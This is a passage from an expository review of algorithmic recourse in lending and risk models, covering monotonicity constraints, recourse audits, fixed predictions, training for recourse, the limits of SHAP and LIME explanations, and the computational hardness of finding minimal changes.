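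Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, a popular tool that explains a prediction with a rule. On a bankruptcy dataset, their method ran the model 24 times and Anchor ran it 1,217 times. On a diabetes dataset, the figures were 16 and 2,967. Anchor's explanation was also wrong in 64.1% of the bankruptcy cases and 18.8% of the diabetes cases, meaning that some possible profile fitted the rule but got a different prediction. The tests were small, with 39 and 69 cases, and Anchor is at a disadvantage because it works on any model and doesn't use monotonicity. Still, the results suggest that merely knowing a model is monotonic makes it much easier to explain.

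It is easy to find one explanation but may be hard to find them all. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a monotonic model has more than about half as many explanations as features is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They did, however, list every explanation for the cases they tested.

Exact explanations are also possible for models that aren't monotonic, but they take more work and require more of the person. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) compute explanations that list which features to change, their new values, and which other features must stay the same. They prove that if these conditions are met, the new decision holds whatever happens to the remaining features. On a laptop, this took an average of 2.1 seconds for XGBoost models and 0.3 seconds for small neural networks, so speed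 isn't the main problem, but the method needs the model's internal structure and a specialised solver to reason about it.

The list of features to freeze can also be long. The average explanation changed two features and froze about eight for the XGBoost models and about 21 for the neural networks. With a monotonic model, the other features can change as long as none of them gets worse. The person can also safely exceed the stated values, which these more general explanations don't guarantee.

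### Which inputs the guarantee covers

All of this assumes the model is monotonic in every feature that might change, but developers usually constrain only some features. In an example that Nair and colleagues built from simulated credit card data, expert knowledge justified constraints on six of the ten features, including late payments and credit inquiries, but not on the four that concerned balances and card use. In the fitted neural network, average card balance and the share of cards used beyond half their limit both had roughly quadratic effects on the estimated risk. An applicant who paid down their cards would therefore have had no guarantee of a lower estimated risk, even though the lender could fairly describe the model as monotonic in the features it had constrained.

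A score can also be monotonic in a feature that the developer constrained but not in the raw data behind it. Suppose the feature is the rise in card use since the previous month, and a lender deducts points for any rise. An applicant who used 30% of their limit in both months loses nothing. Another who used 10% and then 15% loses points, despite using less of their limit in both months.

Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, requires the score to be monotonic in every raw input, such as the card use recorded for each month, to support recourse. If higher use in any month can never help, it is clear which way an applicant should move. Monotonicity in the calculated features alone doesn't ensure this. Tan presents the requirement as an ethical commitment stricter than normal lending practice. It rules out common features such as recent trends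 in card use and months since the last missed payment, although Tan accepts that these can help predict risk.

The stricter version is better for applicants, because they control their spending but not the statistics a lender derives from it. A lender that keeps trend features could at least tell people which of its promises apply to their actual behaviour.

### Flat scores, unknown amounts and linked features

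Monotonicity ensures that an improvement won't hurt an applicant's score, but the score can still stay flat over long stretches. Nair and colleagues point out that tree-based models and scorecards that group values into bands produce scores that stay level and then jump. An applicant could save for a year without any change in score, then qualify with the last few dollars. The jumps are usually small in a model that sums many trees but can be large in a scorecard with only a few broad bands.

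Monotonicity also gives applicants the direction of the change they need but not its size. Those who can read the rule can calculate the size, and the others could find it by trial if the lender let them test hypothetical profiles. As income rises, a monotonic model's decision can switch from refusal to approval only once, so an applicant can repeatedly halve the range that contains the switch. Seven tests are enough to find the required income to the nearest $1,000 anywhere between $48,000 and $112,000. In a non-monotonic model, the decision could switch back and forth, so this search might miss the lowest sufficient income or find one just below a range that the model refuses.

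The most important limit of monotonicity for applicants is that features are often linked. Many actions improve one feature but worsen another, and monotonicity does not determine whether the combined effect helps the applicant. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets length of employment to zero, whereas waiting for a raise improves both.

The effect can be large even under the hypothetical lender's original rule, where the income figure of $58,000 is correct only if nothing else changes. If the refused applicant finds a new job that pays $58,000, their score becomes 58 − 10 − 15 + 0 = 33, two points lower than before. They would need $70,000 to qualify straight after changing jobs, but only $50,000 if they stayed in their current job for two more years.

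Links between features also weaken the test for recourse. An applicant who would be rejected even with the best value of every feature has no recourse. But one who would be accepted with those values may be unable to reach them all at once. For example, someone who takes a new job for its higher salary gives up their tenure at the old one.

Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation can mislead people by leaving out features they should avoid changing. An applicant told only to raise their income might never learn that the lender also counts time in the job. If the lender also said that its model was monotonic in both features, the applicant would know that moving to a better-paid job would help through income and might hurt through time in the job, but not which effect was larger. The formula shows that each of the three years they would give up is worth $4,000 of salary.

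## Does an interpretable model always give people recourse?

An applicant who can read the lender's formula can work out how each change would affect the result, but may find that no change within their power is enough. A change for the worse may also improve the result, or the applicant may misunderstand the formula.

### When no change is enough

Ustun and colleagues prove that a linear model gives everyone recourse if people can freely change all its features and it doesn't give everyone the same decision. A single immutable feature can break this guarantee. Suppose a scorecard gives one point for each of five things an applicant can achieve, such as opening a savings account, and takes off two points for any past default. If approval requires five points, someone with a past default can never be approved, because they can score at most three. The scorecard has only six lines and is monotonic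 in every feature, so readability and monotonicity don't guarantee recourse.

Even the most accurate possible model can deny some people recourse. In an example from Ustun and colleagues, this happens because a feature that people can't change helps to predict the outcome.

To find out who has recourse, they search for the cheapest set of changes that would flip a person's decision:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

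Here x is the person's profile, a is a list of changes to it, A(x) contains the changes the person could make, and +1 means approval. With a linear model, the changes must add enough points to cover the shortfall. The method lists the values that each feature could move to and assigns each a penalty, and a solver chooses at most one new value per feature. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some choices are all-or-nothing. The solver either finds the combination with the lowest penalty or proves that none works. It took less than a tenth of a second per person in the reported experiments.

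The hypothetical lender's refused applicant is ten points short. If they raise their income by k thousand dollars, cut card use by c percentage points and stay in the job for t more years (up to two), they need

k + 0.5c + 4t ≥ 10

Under the limits in the earlier example, which left the applicant one point short, the solver would report that there is no solution.

Costs are harder to define, because a dollar of income and a percentage point of card use aren't comparable. For audits, Ustun and colleagues use the maximum percentile shift:

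cost(a; x) = max over j of |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

where Qⱼ(v) is the share of the population whose value for feature j is v or lower. A cost of 0.25 means that every successful plan moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more.

The same program can produce advice. Ustun and colleagues run it repeatedly, each time excluding the combinations of features it has already found, and call the resulting list of options a "flipset". One credit card customer who was refused could get approved by raising their latest payment from $0 to $790, or by having a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one.

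### How ordinary modelling choices affect recourse

In 2019, Ustun and colleagues used the program to audit fairly standard credit models. They trained logistic regressions on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, using nine settings of a sparsity penalty, which pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. A stronger penalty barely changed the test error, but it raised the median cost of recourse from 0.20 to 0.39 among people who had any. Everyone had recourse under a weak penalty, but some people had none under a strong one because the model had dropped features they could change.

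Dropping features makes a model easier to read, but it can also leave some applicants without recourse, even when the model was kept short for their benefit. Ustun and colleagues warn that a developer who looks only at test error could choose a model that denies some people recourse when an almost equally accurate one would not. They don't claim that sparser models offer less recourse in general.

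A second audit tested the effect of missing data. Lenders have few records of young borrowers, so Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 who were under 35. They set both thresholds to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The difference was smaller for other age groups. A young applicant could have read every weight in the second model and still have needed a much larger change to get approved than under the first.

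They also found that how hard it was to get recourse could differ between men and women with similar predicted risk, even though the model did not use gender. Reading the formula would not reveal this difference, because it depends on the characteristics men and women tend to have.

### Fixed predictions

More recent research calls a decision a fixed prediction if no permitted change to a person's features can alter it. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with 150 people and two yes-or-no features: whether someone has applied before, and whether they are 60 or over. Both can change only from no to yes. Of the 42 people with yes for both, 27 default and 15 repay, so the most accurate model refuses all 42 and approves everyone else. Neither feature can change again for these 42 people, so none of them can get approved, including the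 15 who would have repaid.

Real cases are harder to spot because features constrain each other. Someone who builds up two more years of credit history also becomes two years older, and a person can't be both single and married. Kothari and colleagues handle this by building a reachable set, which contains every profile a person could attain. A solver finds one attainable profile, adds it to the set and looks for a different one until none remain. To keep the search manageable, the method handles unconnected groups of features separately and combines the results.

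An auditor then runs the model on each profile in the set. If every profile gets a refusal, the person's prediction is fixed. This works for any model, interpretable or not, and the auditor can reuse the sets to compare several models. Each feature must have a limited number of values, so the auditor has to group amounts such as income into bands.

Sometimes the auditor doesn't even need to run the model. Let n be the number of people in a dataset who repaid, and m the number of those whose profiles a refused person could reach. Kothari and colleagues prove that the person has recourse under any model for which

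share of repayers wrongly refused < m / n

Suppose 1,000 people repaid their loans, and a refused applicant could change their own profile to match any of 50 of them. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 50 profiles, so the applicant has recourse.

Kothari and colleagues tested three types of model on three lending datasets. The figures are the percentage of refused people with fixed predictions:

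| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Home-equity credit (FICO)** | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| **German credit** | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| **Give Me Some Credit** | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

Logistic regression is the closest of the three to a scorecard, but it did not do meaningfully better than XGBoost. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did much worse on two datasets and far better on the third. The type of model evidently matters less than where its decision boundary falls around the profiles people can reach.

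These percentages probably understate the problem, because Kothari and colleagues included only constraints that apply to everybody, such as the fact that age can't fall, and many people face further limits of their own. The results also cast doubt on earlier audits that treated features separately. On the home-equity data, the 2019 method found apparent recourse for about 99% of people when it enforced only simple limits on each feature. When Kothari and colleagues added the links between features, 22.2% of the people the logistic regression refused had no recourse.

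Fixed predictions can also perpetuate themselves. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so applicants it always refuses can never produce the evidence that would correct the model.

### Groups with no way out

Checking recourse one person at a time can miss people who aren't in the data yet. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore look for whole ranges of profiles in which nobody has recourse. They cite a British model for allocating donated livers that ruled out all young patients, however ill they were.

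Their method, ReVer, works on linear models. It describes a group by a lower and an upper limit on each feature, then writes three requirements as linear inequalities: the person belongs to the group, the change is permitted, and the new score reaches the threshold. Nobody in the group has recourse if these inequalities have no solution. To prove that, ReVer uses Farkas' lemma, which holds that a system Az ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0 such that

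Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy = −1

Multiplying the inequalities by y and adding them up would then give 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. ReVer searches for the largest such group and the multipliers together, with extra steps for features that take only whole values. It took less than five seconds on average.

Lawless and colleagues audited logistic regressions on groups of people who shared the same immutable characteristics. In the Give Me Some Credit data, nobody had recourse in 18.3% of the 715 groups. In the home-equity data, everyone had recourse in 54.2% of the 155 groups. An auditor who checked only the people in the training data would have reported 91.6%, missing possible applicants with fixed predictions in more than a third of the groups.

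ReVer needs only the model and a description of the possible changes, so outsiders can audit a published scorecard without any personal data. Lawless and colleagues did this for the Pennsylvania Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, a points system with 37 features that rates offenders as low risk if they score under five. They let everything in a person's criminal record vary and fixed only age and gender. Even then, two groups could never be rated low risk, including men aged 21 to 25.

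The finding shows that a readable scorecard does not always give people recourse, though whether young men should be able to get a low-risk rating is a question for policymakers. Because the scorecard is public, a defendant's lawyer could at least raise the problem in court.

### When the model rewards the wrong change

A readable model can also give people a route to approval that makes no sense. One of the linear credit models in the 2019 audits subtracts 0.51 from the score for each payment 30 to 59 days late and 0.37 for each payment 90 days late, but adds 0.85 for each payment 60 to 89 days late. As a result, the suggested changes for a 28-year-old applicant include making one payment 60 to 89 days late, up from none.

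Correlated features can produce signs like this. A weight in a linear model reflects what a feature adds once the model has taken the others into account, and people with one kind of late payment often have another. Take a linear regression that predicts default from two counts of late payments, all on a standardised scale. If c₁ and c₂ are the correlations of each count with default and r is the correlation between the counts, the weight on the second count is

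w₂ = (c₂ − r·c₁) / (1 − r²)

With c₁ = 0.30, c₂ = 0.24 and r = 0.9, the second weight is −0.03 / 0.19, or about −0.16. Both kinds of late payment go with more defaults, but the second gets a weight that lowers the predicted risk. The same thing can happen in logistic regression, although it has no equally simple formula, and this is a likely explanation for the credit model.

A weight of this kind may do little harm to predictions, because the two counts usually rise together and the first outweighs the second. But it is terrible as a guide for applicants, because someone who follows it changes one count without changing the other. Requiring the model to be monotonic in late payments would rule out such a weight.

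### The bladder cancer study

Past decisions can also reverse the signs of a model's weights, if the people who seemed most at risk got the most help. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, using data from BOXIT, a British trial of patients with bladder cancer that had not spread into the muscle. The trial enrolled 472 people at 51 sites between 2007 and 2012. Abbas and colleagues analysed 435 of them, excluding those with no recurrence and less than two years of follow-up. The cancer returned in 153 of these 435.

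They trained three models on 18 features: XGBoost without constraints, XGBoost with monotonicity constraints, and a logistic regression. The constraints covered seven features, including tumour stage, tumour grade and age, for which published guidelines indicate that a higher value should mean a higher risk. To test each model, the researchers changed one of these seven features at a time to the next-worse value in the data, kept the other features fixed, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this for every patient across 50 rounds of training and evaluation.

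| Model | Tests in which worse disease or higher age lowered the risk | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **XGBoost, unconstrained** | 47.5% | 0.718 |
| **Logistic regression** | 41.1% | 0.713 |
| **XGBoost, constrained** | 0% | 0.723 |

The zero follows from the constraints, so the notable result is that they did not measurably reduce accuracy. The constrained model's AUC differed from those of the other two models by no more than chance could easily explain.

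Logistic regression, the readable model here, did almost as badly as the unconstrained trees. A linear model has one weight per feature, so a wrong sign affects every patient, whereas the trees can get a feature's direction wrong for only some patients. The weight on carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat form of the cancer, had the wrong sign in all 50 rounds, and the weight on stage had the wrong sign in 41.

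Part of the explanation is that the cancer returned more often in patients at the least advanced stage (45.1%) than in those at the next (28.4%). Abbas and colleagues suspect that doctors treated the more advanced cases more aggressively, which prevented recurrences, but the trial didn't record treatment in a way that could settle this. The reversal in the data can't be the whole explanation, because the unconstrained XGBoost model also lowered the risk for an extra tumour in 19.7% of tests, even though patients with more tumours had more recurrences.

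The study is small, and nobody has yet tested the models on patients from outside the trial. By one standard criterion, a model with 18 features would need 1,454 patients. The constraints mostly stopped the model from using stage, grade and carcinoma in situ, so it relied on other features and didn't capture how dangerous advanced disease is. That is safer than a reversed effect, but a patient shouldn't take it as evidence that stage is unimportant.

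Readability does make such errors easier to catch. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients more intensive care. Researchers noticed only because they could read the model. Even then, someone with medical knowledge had to look at the right line and recognise that it was wrong. A loan applicant would have to do the same to catch an error involving a late payment.

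### When people misread the model

Even a sensible, readable model helps only those who understand it, and units are easy to misread. In the 2019 credit model, the weight on monthly income is 0.000036 per dollar, and the weight on the number of open credit lines and loans is 0.011. An extra $1,000 a month therefore adds 0.036, more than three new credit lines would, but an applicant who overlooked the units might conclude that income hardly counts.

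The best-known experiments on how people use readable models are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). Across several experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its output. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were effectively the same in every version.

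People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict. This should help with recourse, because an applicant has to do much the same thing to plan a change. But participants did not follow the readable model's predictions any more closely, and those who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. If so, an applicant given the full formula could be less likely to question an absurd line in it. However, the participants were pricing apartments with nothing at stake, and a refused applicant may read more carefully.

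*GAM Coach* (2023), by Wang, Vaughan and colleagues, presents a tool that uses an additive model and an integer program to suggest plans for getting a different decision. People can specify which features they are willing to change and by how much. In a study with 41 participants, people found the tool useful and preferred plans they had customised to generic ones. Some discovered counterintuitive patterns in the model while using the tool. This suggests that interaction can help people question a model as well as use it, but the study was small and did not follow anyone as they carried out a plan.

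Neither study compared how often people succeed in changing a real decision when the model is readable and when it isn't. The case for readability therefore relies on evidence that people can predict a short model's output, and on the inference that this helps them change decisions.

### Choosing features and models that leave a way out

Developers can fix some of these problems by redefining a feature. In the audit of credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to an indicator of whether someone had ever defaulted. They identified the cause by running the audit twice, with the feature fixed in one run and free to change in the other. They suggest replacing it with an indicator of whether the person has defaulted recently, which can change as time passes. If the hypothetical lender ignored missed payments after a few years, the refused applicant would regain exactly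 the ten points they need.

Redefining a feature keeps the model readable, but it may discard useful information, and Ustun and colleagues don't report how their suggestion would affect accuracy. Choosing between existing models can improve recourse with almost no loss of accuracy. On the home-equity data, Kothari and colleagues' random forest and XGBoost models had almost the same AUC, about 0.78, but the share of refused people with fixed predictions was nine percentage points lower for XGBoost.

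### Training models to provide recourse

A more ambitious approach is to make recourse part of the training objective. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, train neural networks to minimise the average of

ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · min over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), 1)

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, where g(x) is the score and y the true outcome. The second penalises the model if the person would still be far from approval after making the most helpful change δ among the permitted changes Δ. The number λ sets how much recourse counts relative to accuracy.

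Ross and colleagues compared networks with λ = 0 and λ = 0.8 on four datasets. On bail data, the share of refused people for whom a search found recourse rose from 32% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.9%. On income data, the share rose from 21% to 50% and accuracy fell from 83.0% to 78.7%. Accuracy fell most on COMPAS data, from 66.7% to 56.5%, which is hard to reconcile with Ross and colleagues' description of the method as not noticeably reducing accuracy. They set the thresholds to maximise the F1 score, another measure of performance, which fell by 1.5 to 6.1 points.

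The COMPAS result also shows that a model can easily provide recourse if it gives hardly anyone an unfavourable prediction. The retrained network gave a favourable prediction to 99% of the people who merited one, up from 85%, but a larger share of its favourable predictions were wrong.

This method relies on gradients, which decision trees don't have. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) adapts the idea to trees, drawing on techniques for making them robust to small changes in the input. Since a single small tree is readable, developers can train for recourse and still have a readable model.

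Gradient-boosted trees are the most important case for lenders. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *CERBO*, let a developer request a recourse rate, such as 70% of refused applicants, and a limit on how much effort a change may take. As the method adds trees, it keeps track of a set of affordable profiles for each person in the training data, along with the lowest score that any profile in the set could have. If that lowest score is above the threshold, the person certainly has recourse. After each tree, the method compares the share of refused people with such a certificate, V, with the requested rate, ρ, and updates the weight on recourse:

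new weight = old weight × exp(λ(ρ − V))

where λ now controls the size of each adjustment. The weight rises while too few people have recourse and falls when more than enough do.

The gains in recourse are large relative to the loss of accuracy. On FICO's home-equity data, with a tight limit on effort, an ordinary XGBoost model was 72.8% accurate, and 9% of the people it refused had recourse. CERBO was 71.9% accurate, and 91% of the people it refused had recourse. Hossain and colleagues can also use a separate sample to guarantee a minimum rate of recourse for new applicants with 90% confidence, provided those applicants resemble the sample. In 11 of 12 tests, they could guarantee recourse for at least 70% of refused people.

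A black-box model trained this way can offer recourse to far more people than a readable model that nobody has audited. But applicants can't work out which change to make from a sum of 100 trees, so they depend on the lender to tell them.

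## Can explanations of a black-box model provide recourse instead?

A lender can give applicants advice even if its model is a sum of hundreds of trees. It can run the model on altered copies of an application until one gets approved, then tell the applicant what it altered. Opaque models can therefore support recourse, but the quality of the advice depends heavily on the method that produces it. Applicants who can't read the model also have to trust the lender that the advice is right.

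### Searching for a different decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of search in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. It looks for the profile x′ that gets a different decision and is as close as possible to the person's own profile x:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here f is the score, t is the approval threshold and d is a measure of distance. To make the problem easier to solve, they turn the requirement into a penalty and minimise

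λ(f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the new score is far from the threshold, and the second keeps the changes small. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough to t. This requires only the score's response to small changes in each feature, which the computer can calculate for a neural network of any size.

Without further conditions, the search can change the number of missed payments as freely as any other input. Suppose it measures straight-line distance and counts $1,000 of income, one missed payment, one percentage point of card use and one year in the job as equally large changes. The hypothetical lender's refused applicant is ten points short of approval. The closest approved profile has 0.85 fewer missed payments, four more months in the job and $85 more income. The applicant can't undo missed payments, which in any case come only in whole numbers.

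The remedy is to search only profiles the person could attain, as Ustun and colleagues' program does. If the search may change only income and card use, it recommends an income of $56,000 and card use of 26%, which together add exactly ten points. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) point out in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that an exact search of this kind never overlooks recourse, because if the nearest approved profile is too far for the person to reach, all the others are too.

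The advice still depends on how the lender measures distance. If it recorded card use as a fraction of the limit instead of a percentage, the same search would recommend cutting card use by 20 percentage points and earning an extra $4. Developers usually rescale the features first, for example by how much each varies in the data. But Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan doubt that this variation shows how hard a feature is for a particular person to change.

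### What SHAP and LIME report

American lenders often explain refusals with feature attributions instead. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), they usually calculate SHAP or LIME scores and list the highest-scoring features in a letter to the applicant.

LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the person's profile, fits a simple linear model to the results and reports its weights. Copies closer to the original count for more. SHAP compares the person with a baseline, typically the average applicant. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have the person's values and the others vary as they do in the population. The SHAP attribution for feature j is the average of

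v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)

over every order in which one could add the features, where S contains those added before j. The attributions sum to the difference between the person's score and the average score.

For an additive model such as the hypothetical lender's, each attribution is simply the points the applicant gets for a feature minus the average points for it. Suppose the average applicant earns $50,000, has 0.2 missed payments, uses 40% of their card limit and gets 12 points for time in the job. The average score is then 40, and the refused applicant's 35 breaks down like this:

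| Feature | Applicant's points | Average points | SHAP attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| **Missed payments** | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| **Card use** | −15 | −20 | +5 |
| **Years in job** | 12 | 12 | 0 |

A letter based on these numbers would give the missed payment, which the applicant can't undo, as the reason for the denial. It wouldn't mention card use, because the applicant already does better than average on it. Yet cutting card use to 10% would be enough to get the loan. The attributions are completely accurate, but they measure how the applicant differs from the average, which is a poor guide to what would change the decision.

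### Testing features for responsiveness

Cheon and colleagues propose a different number for each feature, the responsiveness score:

μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = target | a ∈ Aⱼ(x))

Aⱼ(x) contains every permitted change to feature j, along with any linked changes it causes. A feature's score is the share of these changes that lead to approval. In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible changes lead to approval, so the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so its score is 1, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

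Calculating the scores only requires running the model, so the method works on any model. Cheon and colleagues used it to check SHAP and LIME on three lending datasets, with letters that named the four highest-scoring features. The table shows the share of refused people who could have gained approval by changing one feature, and the share whose letter named at least one such feature.

| Dataset and model | One change is enough | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only |
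|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Home-equity, logistic regression** | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| **Home-equity, XGBoost** | 25.3% | 6.8% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| **German credit, logistic regression** | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| **German credit, XGBoost** | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 32.7% |
| **Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression** | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| **Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost** | 76.0% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

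Some of the failures were unavoidable. For the logistic regression on the home-equity data, 22.2% of refused people had no recourse and another 36.8% needed to change at least two features together, so no method could have found a single sufficient change for them. But among the people who did have such a change, SHAP found one for only about half, and LIME for fewer than a fifth. On the German data, SHAP almost never found one. Leaving out immutable features helped a lot there, but most letters still included no change that would work on its own.

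The attributions did just as badly on logistic regression, the most readable model in the test, so opacity can't be the main cause of their failure. A lender with a published scorecard would also mislead applicants if it sent them SHAP scores instead of the scorecard.

A letter can also mislead even when it names the right feature. Cheon and colleagues examined 23,459 people whom an XGBoost model refused, this time keeping amounts such as income exact. One applicant used 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they reduced this to 66%, but not if they reduced it to 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and, if only their income changed, would be approved only if they earned at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME letters named even one feature for which a change in the expected direction would be enough on its own for approval and a larger change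 would not undo it.

Monotonicity constraints on income and card use would prevent both of those odd results. Cheon and colleagues suggest using either a linear model or a stricter score that counts only features meeting all three conditions. The stricter score doesn't require changing the model, but it leaves no feature to list in some applicants' letters.

Responsiveness scores don't show how far to change a feature. They are also zero for anyone who needs to change two features together, so a lender would have to search for combinations separately. Like the audits by Kothari and colleagues, they leave out personal limits on what an applicant can change. Their clearest advantage is for people with fixed predictions. SHAP and LIME still list four features for these people, whereas the list of responsive features is empty, so the lender can see that something is wrong. This matters because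 there can be many such people. On the home-equity data, 53.1% of applicants refused under the XGBoost model had no recourse, compared with 22.3% for the XGBoost model that Kothari and colleagues trained.

### How well do current search methods work?

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) tested 27 methods in *Recourse Bench*, the largest comparison of counterfactual searches. Some methods follow the model's gradients, as Wachter and colleagues do. Others use a solver, search by trial and error, or suggest changes that would make a person more like past applicants whom the model approved.

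On the Give Me Some Credit data, 19 of the 22 methods that ran on a linear model found a successful change for everyone. On a neural network with two hidden layers, 14 of 25 did. A few examples show how widely they differ:

| Method | Success, linear model | Success, neural network | Features changed, neural network | Total time, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wachter and colleagues' search** | 100% | 70% | 7.9 | 38 seconds |
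| **CoGS** | 100% | 98% | 1.3 | 1.5 seconds |
| **CEMSP** | 100% | 100% | 2.2 | 1.1 seconds |
| **DiCE** | 100% | 100% | 7.8 | 349 seconds |
| **PROBE** | 100% | 50% | 9.0 | 764 seconds |

The neural network made the task harder for several methods, but the best ones still found short, successful lists of changes for nearly everyone in a couple of seconds. This is good evidence against the strong claim. The ranking of methods changes between datasets, though, and CEMSP succeeded for only 58% of people on the COMPAS data, with either type of model. PROBE did poorly partly because it looks for changes that still work if people carry them out imprecisely.

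The tests were small, with at most 50 refused people in each, and Ahmed and colleagues ran the methods with the settings from the original publications where they could, instead of tuning each one. A method also counted as successful if the altered profile got the desired decision, even if nobody could attain that profile. On the linear model, four methods changed all 20 inputs, apparently including sex and age group, which the benchmark lists as immutable, so their advice would be useless to a real applicant.

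Some methods summarise recourse for whole groups. AReS, from Rawal and Lakkaraju's *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), produces a short set of rules, each of which describes a group and recommends a change for its members. T-CREx, from *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* by Bewley and colleagues (2024), fits decision trees that imitate the model and extracts rules from them. These summaries let outsiders compare the changes that different groups would need to make. But a rule that works for most of a group can fail for some members, so a lender should test it on an applicant's own profile before recommending it.

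### Is the smallest change hard to find?

A search may find a change that works without finding the smallest one. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to find the fewest features a person must change to get a different decision, assuming every feature is a yes-or-no answer.

The problem is easy for a linear model. One ranks the features by how far switching each would move the score in the right direction, then switches them in that order until the decision changes.

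For a decision tree, one works up from the leaves. A leaf costs 0 if it holds the desired decision and infinity if it doesn't. The cost of each question is then

min(cost of the "no" branch + [answer is yes], cost of the "yes" branch + [answer is no])

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true of the person and 0 otherwise. In other words, taking the branch that doesn't match the person's current answer costs one change. The cost at the top of the tree is the smallest number of changes needed. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the tree.

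For neural networks, the problem is NP-complete. Suppose a model approves applicants only if they meet at least one condition from each pair on a list. If one pair is a guarantor or a savings account, and the other is a savings account or a permanent job, opening a savings account is enough. With hundreds of overlapping pairs, finding the fewest conditions to meet is the vertex cover problem. No method can solve it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. A neural network can represent any such list, so the problem for networks is at least as hard.

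Monotonicity doesn't remove this difficulty. Meeting an extra condition never hurts an applicant under such a rule, so the network that represents the list is monotonic, and the proof applies to monotonic networks too.

Sums of trees are also much harder than single trees. For a closely related problem, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method for tree ensembles or neural networks can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the smallest one.

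These results support the common view that simple models are easier to explain, but they matter less for recourse than they seem to. They concern the worst case, and the solver that Ignatiev and colleagues used found exact answers for real XGBoost models in a couple of seconds. Applicants also don't need the smallest change. For a monotonic model, the method of Marques-Silva and colleagues quickly finds a set of features to change that includes no unnecessary ones, though another set might be smaller. If only a few features have to change, the algorithm by Blanc and colleagues can find every smallest set, which would give the applicant a choice. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of features that must change, so it doesn't contradict the hardness result.

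The ranking of models also depends on the question asked. Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of a person's answers that is enough to determine the decision is NP-complete even for decision trees, but easy for linear models. They avoid defining interpretability by computational difficulty, because such difficulty is a poor guide to what people find easy to understand.

### When similar people need different advice

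Fokkema and colleagues prove that an attribution method can't always be both "recourse sensitive" and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if it points each person towards a change that would work, whenever they have one within reach. It is robust if it is continuous, so that tiny differences between people never cause a jump in the advice. Robustness seems a reasonable requirement, since it means that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical advice. Counterfactual explanations count as attributions here, because subtracting the old profile from the new one gives a number for each feature.

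The theorem has four main conditions:

- The person can change their features by at most some distance δ, which is greater than zero.
- Whether a change satisfies them depends only on the model's output before and after it.
- There is some output that doesn't satisfy them but from which a change to another output would.
- There is room to move along some straight line longer than δ.

Under these conditions, there is always some continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and robust. A model that approves people at both ends of a scale illustrates the idea of the proof. People near the low end can get approved only by moving down, and people near the high end only by moving up. Some people in the middle can do either. The attribution must therefore be negative on one side and positive on the other, so unless it jumps, it equals zero somewhere in between. An attribution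 of zero amounts to advising no change, but the person who receives it could have got approved by moving.

Fokkema and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a program that accepts a profile photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photo, SHAP, LIME and the other methods each gave every pixel the same value. Making the background darker would have got the photo accepted, but nobody could have learned that from the attributions.

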